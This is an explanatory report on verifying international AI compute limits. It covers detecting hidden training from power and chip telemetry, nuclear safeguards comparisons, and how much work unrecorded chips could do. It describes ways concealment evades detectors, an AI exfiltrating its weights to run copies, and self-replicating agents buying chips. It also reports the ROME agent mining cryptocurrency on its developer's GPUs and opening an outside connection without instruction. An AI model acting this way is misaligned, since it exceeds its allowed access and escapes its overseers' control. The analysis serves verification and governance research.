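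The strongest form of concealment tested hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings. But a large training run lasts for weeks or months, so the auditor can combine the evidence from many recordings. The combined test flagged 44 percent of these concealed runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. Most of the runs that went undetected for a day would probably have stayed undetected, because the evidence from their recordings did not build up over time.

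In a small experiment, this form of concealment also meant that a model needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same quality, or 81 percent more after the researchers tuned the training to suit the concealment. The model had only 30 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a leading model has, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open whether the increase would be similar at full scale.

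None of the power readings came from a real data center, which is the main weakness of these results. The researchers took their model of training from published work based on measurements of GPUs and data centers, but they had to write the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Their main results also assume that the rhythm reaches the meter intact, but some operators deliberately steady their load, as Meta does to protect the electrical system.

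Innocent activities can have a similar rhythm. A chip's own power management can oscillate about once every two or three seconds, and a batch of evaluations may repeat the same calculation in lockstep. An auditor could keep a list of the known rhythms at each site, much as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments. If a data center is permitted to run small training jobs, the method would detect those as well. Telling a small permitted run from a large forbidden one would require an estimate of how much computing each had done, which the energy total does not provide.

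Measurements closer to the chips contain more detail. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They built a classifier from 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, and it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the most difficult disguised runs when it had not been trained on that disguise. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training is hard to hide completely because a model needs about three times as much computation to learn from a piece of text as to process it.

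Their readings come from the operator's own chips, so the method works only if the operator cannot falsify them. The hardware to guarantee that does not yet exist. An auditor could instead clamp a current sensor onto the cable that supplies each chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests such a sensor, which measures only current but takes millions of readings a second. Kimpson and colleagues cite 97 percent accuracy for this type of sensor on a single GPU.

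*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the current drawn by an H200, the H100's successor, with recordings of permitted work. The tests include disguised training and reference recordings corrupted by the operator, but not an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise in response to the detector. Fitting a sensor to every chip would also be a much larger job than metering a building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a few standard meters could cover a whole data center, while precise readings from each chip might require changes to the server design.

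All of these methods are mainly for detecting training, because most proposed agreements would restrict training. They are less useful against other hidden AI activity. An AI system running extra copies of itself would need inference, and in a data center that serves millions of users, those copies would do the same kind of calculation as the legitimate workload. An auditor who correctly ruled out training would still not know whether such copies were running.

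### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

In one reported case, an AI agent used its developer's chips for work that nobody had assigned. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, an agent that writes software and operates other programs. The researchers are affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). During reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well, ROME began using some of the training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside computer, which could have given that computer a way in. The researchers report that no prompt had asked for either action.

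The researchers first noticed a problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged security violations by the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. They initially suspected a badly configured server or an intruder. When the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs, they compared the times with their system records and training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself.

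This account mentions neither electricity readings nor a chip count. A count would not have revealed the mining, because every GPU was in its place. Readings from the chips themselves might have helped, since Rahman and Tajdari's data included 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining that their classifier had to distinguish from training. A meter on the building would have been less likely to reveal the mining, because the chips were supposed to be busy anyway and mining changed only what they were computing.

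Mining was also unusually easy to detect from its network traffic, because a miner has to communicate with outside computers to be paid. Hidden work that stayed inside the data center would not have triggered a firewall that watches outgoing connections. The researchers do not report how many GPUs the agent diverted or for how long, so the diverted computing cannot be compared with the amount a power meter could miss.

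## What nuclear accounting shows about precision

Nuclear inspectors have worked with imperfect measurements for far longer than anyone has monitored AI chips. Their records show how large an error to expect from a well-run accounting system and how long a discrepancy can go unexplained.

### Soviet uranium and the Urals power grid

In the 1950s, American intelligence analysts tried to use the electricity consumption of Soviet atomic plants to estimate how much bomb material they were making. Henry Lowenhaupt wrote in *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, that a plant's output was directly proportional to its power consumption.

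The CIA tried two methods. Its economists estimated how much electricity a region generated, subtracted ordinary consumption and attributed the remainder to atomic plants. Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, tried to trace the power lines. In 1958 he found a Soviet magazine photograph of the control room for the Urals grid, with a diagram of the network on its wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, but Reeves recognised one hydroelectric station from the arrangement of its transmission lines. He spent months identifying the rest, using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken from balloons.

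In April 1959, Reeves estimated that the uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and the images indicated that his figure was about 10 percent too high. That check was another estimate from photographs, because the United States had no access to the plant's meters.

This was more accurate than most of Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment, but Reeves already knew roughly where the plant was. His margin of error was 150 megawatts, as much as he thought the Soviet plutonium reactor at Kyshtym used. Today, that much electricity would power about 150,000 H100s.

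Analysts sometimes learned of a material flow from an informant rather than by calculation. In December 1946, as Lowenhaupt recounts in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, an East German engineer volunteered that his factory was making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. American intelligence had been waiting for such a lead on the Soviet atomic program.

### The smallest loss that inspectors can expect to notice

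The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from civilian plants to build them. Its inspectors use the balance equation from the start of this report and call the result "material unaccounted for". The IAEA's safeguards glossary, last revised in 2022, gives the expected error in an operator's material balance as a standard deviation of 0.2 percent of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 percent at a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and 25 percent for stored waste.

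The glossary also defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. An advisory group to the IAEA recommended that inspectors have a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5 percent of the time, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

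The standard example is Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year containing about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project for the plant, notes in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2009) that a 1 percent error there would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. *890 Tons of TEPCO N-Fuel kept at Aomori reprocessing plant* (The Nation, 2025) reports that Rokkasho was still under construction in October 2025, so her figure is based on the plant's design.

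The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect follows in two steps. If nothing is missing, the measured balance varies around zero with a standard deviation σ of 80 kilograms. It will exceed 1.645σ, or 132 kilograms, by chance 5 percent of the time, so inspectors who accept that rate of false alarms set the alarm there. If someone has removed an amount L, the balance varies around L instead. For 95 percent of readings to be above the alarm level, L has to be another 1.645σ higher:

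L = (1.645 + 1.645) × σ = 3.29 × 80 ≈ 263 kilograms

That is enough plutonium for about 33 bombs. Smaller losses are much less likely to raise an alarm:

| Plutonium missing after a year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5 percent |
| 8 kilograms | 6 percent |
| 80 kilograms | 26 percent |
| 132 kilograms | 50 percent |
| 263 kilograms | 95 percent |

Marvin Miller, a safeguards specialist at MIT, reached nearly the same result in 1990. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports his figure as 246 kilograms, which implies a throughput of about 7,500 kilograms a year. The IAEA's expected error was 1 percent then and still is. To detect a loss of 8 kilograms by the same standard, inspectors would need an error of about 0.03 percent.

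Tolerating more false alarms would not close the gap. Lyman argues that people have been willing to accept more of them for the sake of security since the September 11, 2001 attacks. But if the error is 80 kilograms, inspectors who want a 95 percent chance of catching an 8-kilogram loss would have to raise a false alarm in 94 percent of the years when nothing was missing. Kuperman and colleagues add that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore a detection system or even switch it off.

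Calculating the plant's material balance more often is more promising. In one week, Rokkasho would handle about 154 kilograms of plutonium. A 1 percent error would be about 1.5 kilograms, and the smallest detectable loss would be about 5 kilograms. Miller found that weekly balances could catch someone who took 8 kilograms at once. But emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so operators would have to estimate much of the material while it was still moving through the pipes.

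Weekly balances are also less effective against slow theft. Someone who wanted 8 kilograms in a year could take about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly error. Inspectors could add up the 52 balances, and if the errors were independent, they would partly cancel. The standard deviation for the year would then be 1.54 × √52, or about 11 kilograms, and the detectable loss would be about 36 kilograms. If every reading shared the same bias, the errors would not cancel, and the yearly error would be 80 kilograms again.

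The IAEA supplements the balance with seals on tanks, cameras and short-notice inspections, and Johnson recommends these measures because of the 80-kilogram error. Kuperman and colleagues reply that cameras and seals cannot cover all the pipes, valves and pumps in a reprocessing plant. Jones (2020), in *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?*, concludes that countries without nuclear weapons should not have such plants at all. These critics oppose the spread of reprocessing, but the figures of 1 percent and 8 kilograms come from the IAEA.

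### Missing plutonium at Tokai and Sellafield

Errors in practice have sometimes been much larger than 1 percent. A plant at Tokai in Japan began making reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium powders in 1988, and its operators soon noticed powder sticking to the equipment inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle plutonium. Their instrument for measuring this residue in place had an error of about 15 percent. By 1994, 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for. Even if all of it was stuck in the gloveboxes, the measurement could be off by about 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb had been taken.

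The IAEA asked the operator, PNC, to cut the gloveboxes open. PNC resisted until an American advocacy group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that less than 10 kilograms remained unexplained. The IAEA's goal for this kind of material was to detect a diversion within a month. It has never accused Japan of intending to divert any material.

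Tokai's older reprocessing plant had an even larger discrepancy. In January 2003, Japan acknowledged that the plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than it should have received since 1977. A few months later, officials attributed 147 kilograms of that to waste and radioactive decay, which left 59 kilograms unexplained. Kuperman and colleagues question how anyone could know those amounts so precisely. The IAEA warns that someone hiding a diversion could use unverified entries for waste or decay to set a balance to any value they want. Someone could hide missing chips in a data center's accounts the same way, by falsely recording them as scrapped.

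At Britain's THORP reprocessing plant, on the Sellafield site, a broken pipe leaked 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium and 19 tonnes of uranium. The pipe fed one of the tanks the operator used to measure incoming material for its accounts. Even so, the accounting staff did not notice a discrepancy until March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, and it took another month to confirm the cause.

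The accounts still revealed the leak before the plant's safety instruments did, several of which were malfunctioning. At a plant with Rokkasho's expected error, a single yearly balance would also detect a loss of 190 kilograms about three times in four. The delay therefore probably had more to do with how the operator, BNFL, used its accounts than with the accuracy of its instruments. In 2001, BNFL and European inspectors had declared that near-real-time accounting was "fully operational" at THORP. After the leak, BNFL said its accounting system was meant to provide overall balances, not to track material from day to day.

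Nobody was trying to hide either of these losses. A careful thief would keep each removal small enough for measurement error to hide it, and so would not need to falsify any records. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for).

### The program that Iraq did not declare

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections of its declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large weapons program at sites Iraq had never declared. The nuclear accounts had not revealed the program because it largely bypassed them, rather than diverting material from a declared site. Lecture slides from 2004 on MIT OpenCourseWare list several routes by which a country might get a bomb, and note that traditional safeguards were designed to detect only that kind of diversion.

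The IAEA responded in 1993 with a plan to check the completeness of a country's declarations as well as their correctness. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary. Countries that accept it must report more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to places beyond the declared plants. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, which may contain traces of undeclared work.

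These powers have helped, but according to Lyman, the IAEA's own head of safeguards conceded that they could not ensure that inspectors would find every undeclared site. They also depend on a country's cooperation. In August 2012, the IAEA reported that Iran had not diverted its declared material, but said it could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material, partly because Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors can also lose track of declared material. After the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, Sokolski's *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds* (2025) listed where all the country's enriched uranium and centrifuges were among the things that outsiders wanted to know.

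Once the IAEA concludes that a country has no undeclared material or activities, it may reduce its inspections at some declared plants. It had done so in 47 countries by 2010. Kuperman and colleagues object that the policy assumes inspectors can find every secret plant, where a thief would have to process diverted material. If the IAEA wrongly concluded that there were none, it would also be inspecting less at the declared plants the material could come from.

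*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adapts the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. Verifiers would confirm that declared computing matched the operator's description, and would separately look for undeclared computing, both in known data centers and at hidden sites. Power meters and chip inventories in known data centers, like the IAEA's plutonium balances, would not reveal a hidden site, however accurate they became.

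### Counting chips and measuring their use

Unlike dissolved plutonium, which is a bulk material, chips can be counted individually, so an inventory of a million chips can be as exact as an inventory of ten.

Inspectors do not even have to look at every one. The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Suppose a data center lists 100,000 chips (N) and 1,000 of them are missing or fake (D). Checking 300 at random (n) gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, which means accepting a 5 percent chance of finding none (β). For the same chance of detection, inspectors need to check about 3,000 chips if 100 are missing or fake, and about 26,000 if 10 are. Precision therefore depends on how many chips inspectors are willing to check.

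The method would also work on a far larger scale. If a world register listed 20 million chips and 10,000 of the entries were false, checking about 6,000 would give the same 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. But the formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a false entry. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site during an inspection, and a data center operator could try both with chips. Sampling also tests only declared items, so inspectors using it would have found nothing wrong with Iraq's declaration.

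No such register exists. Researchers estimate the world's stock of chips from revenue and prices, so for now the total is like a bulk measurement, with an uncertainty well above 1 percent. Even 1 percent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000, which would need roughly 200 megawatts. If the standard deviation were 1 percent, as it is for plutonium, the smallest loss an auditor could reliably detect would be 3.29 times as large, or about 665,000 H100-equivalents.

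The amount that could be hidden also grows with the total. If the stock grew by a factor of 2.6 again, as it did in the year to mid-2026, 1 percent of the new total would be about 525,000 H100-equivalents. To keep the potential hidden amount from growing, auditors would have to reduce their percentage error as fast as the industry expands. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with larger plants, because a bomb takes the same amount of plutonium whatever the size of the plant.

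Auditing each site separately would lower the detection threshold but produce more false alarms. If the 20.2 million were spread evenly over 100 sites, each measured to 1 percent, an auditor could reliably detect a loss of about 6,600 at any one site. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each site, about five honest operators would be wrongly suspected in each round. Someone could hide 500 at each site, or 50,000 in all, and raise the expected number of alarms only from five to about eight. Adding up the results would probably expose this if the errors at different sites were independent, but not if every site's meters had the same bias.

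How the chips are used is harder to verify than how many there are, because computing time is a flow that auditors must infer from measurements. Still, the best results for a single A100 are close to what nuclear inspectors achieve. A detectable loss of 263 kilograms is 3.3 percent of Rokkasho's yearly plutonium, while Kimpson and colleagues' two tightest bounds on hidden compute are 5.9 and 3.0 percent of the chip's capacity. The comparison is rough because those bounds apply to one chip and depend on strong assumptions about the hidden work.

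Plutonium can also be measured later. Workers at Tokai could open the gloveboxes years afterwards and recover most of what was missing, but nobody can recover last month's chip-hours. However, hidden computing has to keep drawing power, which gives auditors repeated chances to detect it, while stolen plutonium can sit unnoticed in a sealed container.

When an auditor finds a discrepancy, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests first requesting clarification, then inspecting the suspect site more closely, with a shutdown of some or all of the operator's AI computing as an emergency measure. At Tokai, PNC refused closer inspection until the dispute became public. A data center operator would have similar reasons to refuse, since a shutdown would be expensive and inspectors might see trade secrets.

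Nuclear inspectors have an agreed figure for the amount of material that matters, called a "significant quantity", although critics dispute it. In 1994 the American environmental group NRDC asked the IAEA to cut its significant quantities to an eighth, which would make the figure for plutonium 1 kilogram. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which is less than a millionth of the world total, so enforcing it would require counting individual chips.

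## How much an AI could do with compute that escapes the count

To agree on a significant quantity for AI chips, governments would need to estimate how much work a given number of chips can do. A useful test case is a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts, because satellite searches become unreliable below roughly that size. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the chips would cost a little over $300 million. The site's output can be converted into human work by counting the text it could produce or by pricing its computing time, but the two methods give answers that differ by a factor of about 16,000.

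### The site's output as text

Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures for one day of serving its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports that the service used an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800s each, or 1,814 chips, and produced 168 billion output tokens. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for China, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed, so each one counts as an H100-equivalent. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce:

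168 billion × (10,000 ÷ 1,814) ≈ 926 billion tokens a day

A person writing 10 tokens a second for eight hours would produce 288,000 tokens, so the site would match the output of about 3.2 million such people. Ten tokens a second is about 450 words a minute, which is faster than anyone writes and somewhat above the 380 words a minute that Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* uses as the speed of human thought.

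DeepSeek's chips served real users, whose demand rose and fell. A hidden operator could queue work and keep its chips busier. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) reports a test by the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models. Each eight-H100 server produced 22,300 output tokens a second from a DeepSeek model. Per chip, that is 2.6 times DeepSeek's own average, and it would raise the total to 8.4 million people. The developers of vLLM, a rival program, report 2,200 tokens a second for each H200, which has the H100's peak speed but more memory. At that rate the total would be 6.6 million.

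Those tests used models from the same generation, and the best downloadable models have since grown larger. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists a July 2026 cost of $1.41 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on Nvidia's B300 chips. If the site's computing time is worth $480,000 a day, as calculated below, it would pay for 340 billion tokens a day, or the text of about 1.2 million people. The total has therefore stayed in the millions, while each token now comes from a much more capable model.

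The type of chip matters too, because H100-equivalents measure only peak speed. Agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, also depend on memory and on the links between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI estimates that, by mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell generation held half of the computing capacity of all AI chips sold but about 73 percent of their capacity to run agents. An unrecorded H100-equivalent of Blackwell hardware could therefore run about 2.7 times as many agents as an H100-equivalent of other chips.

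### The site's output as money

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a site with 10,000 of them has compute worth $480,000 a day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The site's compute would cover that use for 200 researchers, or for only 21 people at the 90th percentile, who used $23,000 a day.

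This conversion changes quickly. In mid-August the median was just over $600 a day, by OpenAI's earlier count, so the same money would have covered almost 800 researchers. That number fell over the next two months, though the site was no less capable, because OpenAI's staff gave their agents much more to do. Matching one researcher's use now takes more computing.

OpenAI found that its agents did 5.7 agent-workdays of work per researcher each day in October, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work. At that rate, 200 researchers would have about 1,100 agent-workdays each day. The agents finished 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight.

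### Why the answers are so far apart

The gap between 3.2 million people and 200 researchers has two parts, and the first is the price of a token. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's output cost about 52 cents per million tokens, whereas Epoch AI used a price of $10 per million for OpenAI's GPT-5, about 19 times as much. A developer's prices have to cover training, staff and idle capacity as well as the chips that answer a request, and its models may be larger than DeepSeek's. A hidden operator running a copied model would avoid much of that expense.

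The second part is how many tokens a task consumes. If all of a researcher's $2,400 went on output tokens at $10 per million, it would buy 240 million, which is 833 times what the imaginary writer produces in a day. Agents use many tokens because they reason at length, retry failed steps and work in parallel. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. Multiplying 19 by 833 gives the full factor of about 16,000.

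The true split is different because much of the money spent on running an agent goes to processing input. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes agent sessions in which more than 95 percent of the input was text the model had already processed and stored. Reusing that text takes little compute but still requires memory and time.

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to measure work more directly. It estimated that OpenAI had 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models and produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing this output by the number of tokens a person would produce at the speed of thought gave the equivalent of 80 million human workers. On software tasks that METR had timed with human programmers, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, which gave 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the methods to reach an estimate of 7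 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These estimates apply only to tasks that the AI could already do.

The table scales that estimate down to 10,000 chips and sets it beside the others. It also includes an older method that Epoch AI mentions, which divides a computer's speed by the human brain's estimated 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Basis for the conversion | What 10,000 H100-equivalents would match |
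|---|---|
| Text, at the speed LMSYS measured | 8.4 million people |
| Text, at DeepSeek's average speed in service | 3.2 million people |
| Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 | 146,000 workers (8,000 to 6 million) |
| Operations performed by a brain | About 2,000 people |
| AI use of OpenAI's median researcher | 200 researchers |

The text figures apply better to bulk work such as translating stolen documents or writing fraudulent emails. They overstate what the site could do in research or programming, where most tokens go on intermediate steps. The figure of 200 researchers understates the site's capacity, because a hidden operator would not pay list prices. Epoch AI's estimate is the most relevant to skilled work, though it comes from a 2025 model and its interval is very wide. Even the bottom of that interval is about 8,000 workers, the size of a large organisation.

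The operator's choice of model could matter more than the number of chips. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents could run on the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027. If they ran nonstop, agents using the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same hardware would work as many hours as 8 billion employees, 11 to 57 times as many.

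### Using a model that somebody else trained

Most proposals to limit AI through hardware focus on training, because it needs the most computing in one place. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The hidden site would need about 19 months to do as many if it ran 8-bit operations at half its peak speed. By then, other developers would probably have released a better model.

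A hidden project does not have to train a model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on their own chips. An AI system that smuggled its own parameters out of its developer's network could run copies of itself in the same way.

Such models can already do harmful work cheaply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. At that price, the hidden site's $480,000 a day would cover 480 attempts, though some targets would be harder to attack.

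A useful installation needs far fewer than 10,000 chips. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Two servers with eight H100s each together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for the model and the working memory of a number of agents. They would draw about 16 kilowatts. Sixteen H100s is the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H200s would count the same under that limit, but they have 2,256 gigabytes and could hold a model nearly three times as large as V4 Pro.

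### Chips scattered across the internet

The 10,000 chips could therefore form 625 separate pairs of servers, each running its own copy of the model. The copies would hardly need fast connections to each other, because agents can coordinate by exchanging text and files over an ordinary internet line.

Even a single copy of a model could be split between two buildings. The first half of the model would send the second half a list of numbers for each token. If each list has 10,000 one-byte numbers, a connection of 1 gigabit a second can carry 12,500 tokens a second. At DeepSeek's average rate, 16 chips would produce about 17,000 tokens a second, so the connection would slow them only moderately. Sending data between the buildings would also delay each token, but an operator can make up for that by running many agents at once.

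Training is harder to spread across locations because the machines have to exchange updates to the whole model. Sending one byte for each of 1.6 trillion parameters over the same line would take about three and a half hours, whereas a training cycle in a data center lasts about a second. Researchers have developed methods that exchange updates less often or compress them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect low-bandwidth training to make compute limits harder to enforce, because a large run would no longer need a large site.

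This difference makes one of the more practical proposals much less useful against hidden agents. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting chips communicate quickly only within small groups, such as 128 chips, and limiting each group's connection to the outside. That connection would carry the text that goes in and out of a running model but not the updates needed for a large training run, so agents could still work and coordinate with one another.

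Scattering the chips also gives people more chances to notice them. If each of the 625 sites had a 1 percent chance of discovery in a given month, the chance that all would go undiscovered that month is 0.99⁶²⁵, or about 0.2 percent. On average, investigators would find about six. But if nothing connected the sites, losing six would remove only 1 percent of the capacity, and the operator might replace it. One seized server could expose the other sites if it contained payment records or addresses that led to them.

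Some dispersed computing is never included in the accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips and leave open whether gaming graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement. Gaming cards have less memory and slower connections than AI chips, so they suit smaller models. But people own very large numbers of them, and nobody is trying to match each one to an owner.

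### How quickly the threshold falls

The amount of work that fits into 10 megawatts also grows over time. At the rates Scher and Thiergart cite for algorithms and chips, a 100-megawatt task shrinks to 10 megawatts in about 18 months. For other rates, the time in years is:

t = ln(100 ÷ 10) ÷ ln(a × b)

Here a is the factor by which the computation needed for a fixed ability falls each year, and b is the factor by which computation per watt rises each year. The 18-month figure assumes a = 3 and b = 1.6. At those rates, the task would need 1 megawatt after another 18 months and 100 kilowatts 18 months after that. At 100 kilowatts, a utility or someone studying satellite images would have little chance of recognising the site.

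More recent measurements suggest a faster decline for running models. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes research showing that no other transformative technology has become cheaper this quickly. If power fell as fast as cost, the drop from 100 megawatts to 10 would take 13 months at the slowest rate and 4 months at the fastest. Power has probably fallen less, since prices also reflect competition between developers.

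Estimates of hardware efficiency vary widely. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* advertises up to 25 times more performance per watt for the GB300, one of its Blackwell chips, than for the H100's generation when running DeepSeek V4 Pro. Over the three years between the two generations, that best case works out to a factor of 2.9 a year, well above 1.6. By Epoch AI's calculations, a GB300 has eight times an H200's capacity to run agents and uses about twice the power, so the gain per watt is about fourfold. In a check with another AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the throughput Epoch AI had calculated.

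Forecasts for Nvidia's next chips, Vera Rubin, differ even more. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports early results of up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, while Epoch AI expects about 2.2 times the capacity per chip. Nvidia's figure comes from the operating conditions that most favour the new chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that, over the year to mid-2026, the total capacity of all chips sold grew 4.6-fold for running agents and 2.6-fold for computing. Each H100-equivalent could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

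A hidden site benefits from better hardware only if it can obtain new chips. If inspectors tracked every chip from the factory, which is the aim of the treaty proposals, the site would have to keep its old chips and could gain only from better software. If software improved threefold a year, the resources needed for a task would fall by a factor of ten in 25 months, compared with 18 months for a site that can replace its hardware. Chip tracking would slow this decline, but anyone with an internet connection could still get better models and software.

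### What physics allows

Today's chips use far more energy than the physical minimum for computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 running at its rated 700 watts and full 8-bit speed uses 0.35 picojoules per operation, about 120 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

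That comparison slightly overstates the chip's inefficiency, because an operation on 8-bit numbers erases more than one bit. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would be using over 100,000 times the minimum energy. Efficiency could improve 1.6-fold every year for about 25 years before reaching that limit. In principle, a computer that avoided erasing information could use even less energy. Engineering problems may stop progress much sooner, but Landauer's limit is no reason to expect that the amount of computing a 10-megawatt site can do will soon stop growing.

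The human brain is a more practical comparison, since it is a physical object that does skilled work on about 20 watts. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it uses 0.02 picojoules for each, roughly one-eighteenth of the H100's figure. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would perform as many operations as 20,000 brains. Hardware as efficient as the brain could match 500,000 brains on the same 10 megawatts, and 5,000 on a hidden load of 100 kilowatts.

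Epoch AI warns that the number of operations a brain performs is highly uncertain. The brain's power use, 20 watts, is much better established, but nobody knows whether AI will ever use energy as efficiently. Anyone proposing a permanent limit in megawatts would have to explain why AI systems in a small building could not eventually do what several thousand human brains can.

### Agents that copy themselves

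Some researchers worry that AI agents could acquire chips for themselves, run copies of their own model on them and use the copies to acquire more chips. METR analysed this possibility in 2024 and found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching large numbers. Criminals and small companies already do most of what the agents would have to do, including obtaining money and renting servers.

Growth would depend on whether the agents earned more than their chips cost. At $2 per chip-hour, a pair of eight-H100 servers rents for $768 a day. If the agents running on them earned 50 percent more than the rent each month and spent everything on renting more servers, one pair would become 625 pairs, or all 10,000 chips, in about 16 months. If they earned 10 percent less than the rent, they would run out of money. The first case also assumes that their market does not fill up, nobody freezes their accounts,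 and cloud companies keep accepting them as customers.

Rented chips would appear in any physical account, because the cloud company would have both the hardware and a paying customer for it on its books. Only buying or stealing chips would add to the number that go unrecorded.

Other researchers accept that a few agents might survive this way but doubt they could become powerful. They expect governments and manufacturers to cut the agents off from most of the chip supply once the threat is obvious. Larger numbers of agents would also leave more traces, and legitimate developers would have far more computing power. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, 110 times the hidden site's 10,000. The site would have about 0.03 percent of the world's total by mid-2026 and would have to grow 2.6-fold a year to keep that share.

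That advantage matters less where an attacker needs to succeed only once. In the Firefox test, the defenders had already found the flaws and written the fixes, and GLM 5.3 exploited the delay before users received them. Giving the defenders ten times as much compute would not have shortened that delay unless it also led people to install updates sooner.

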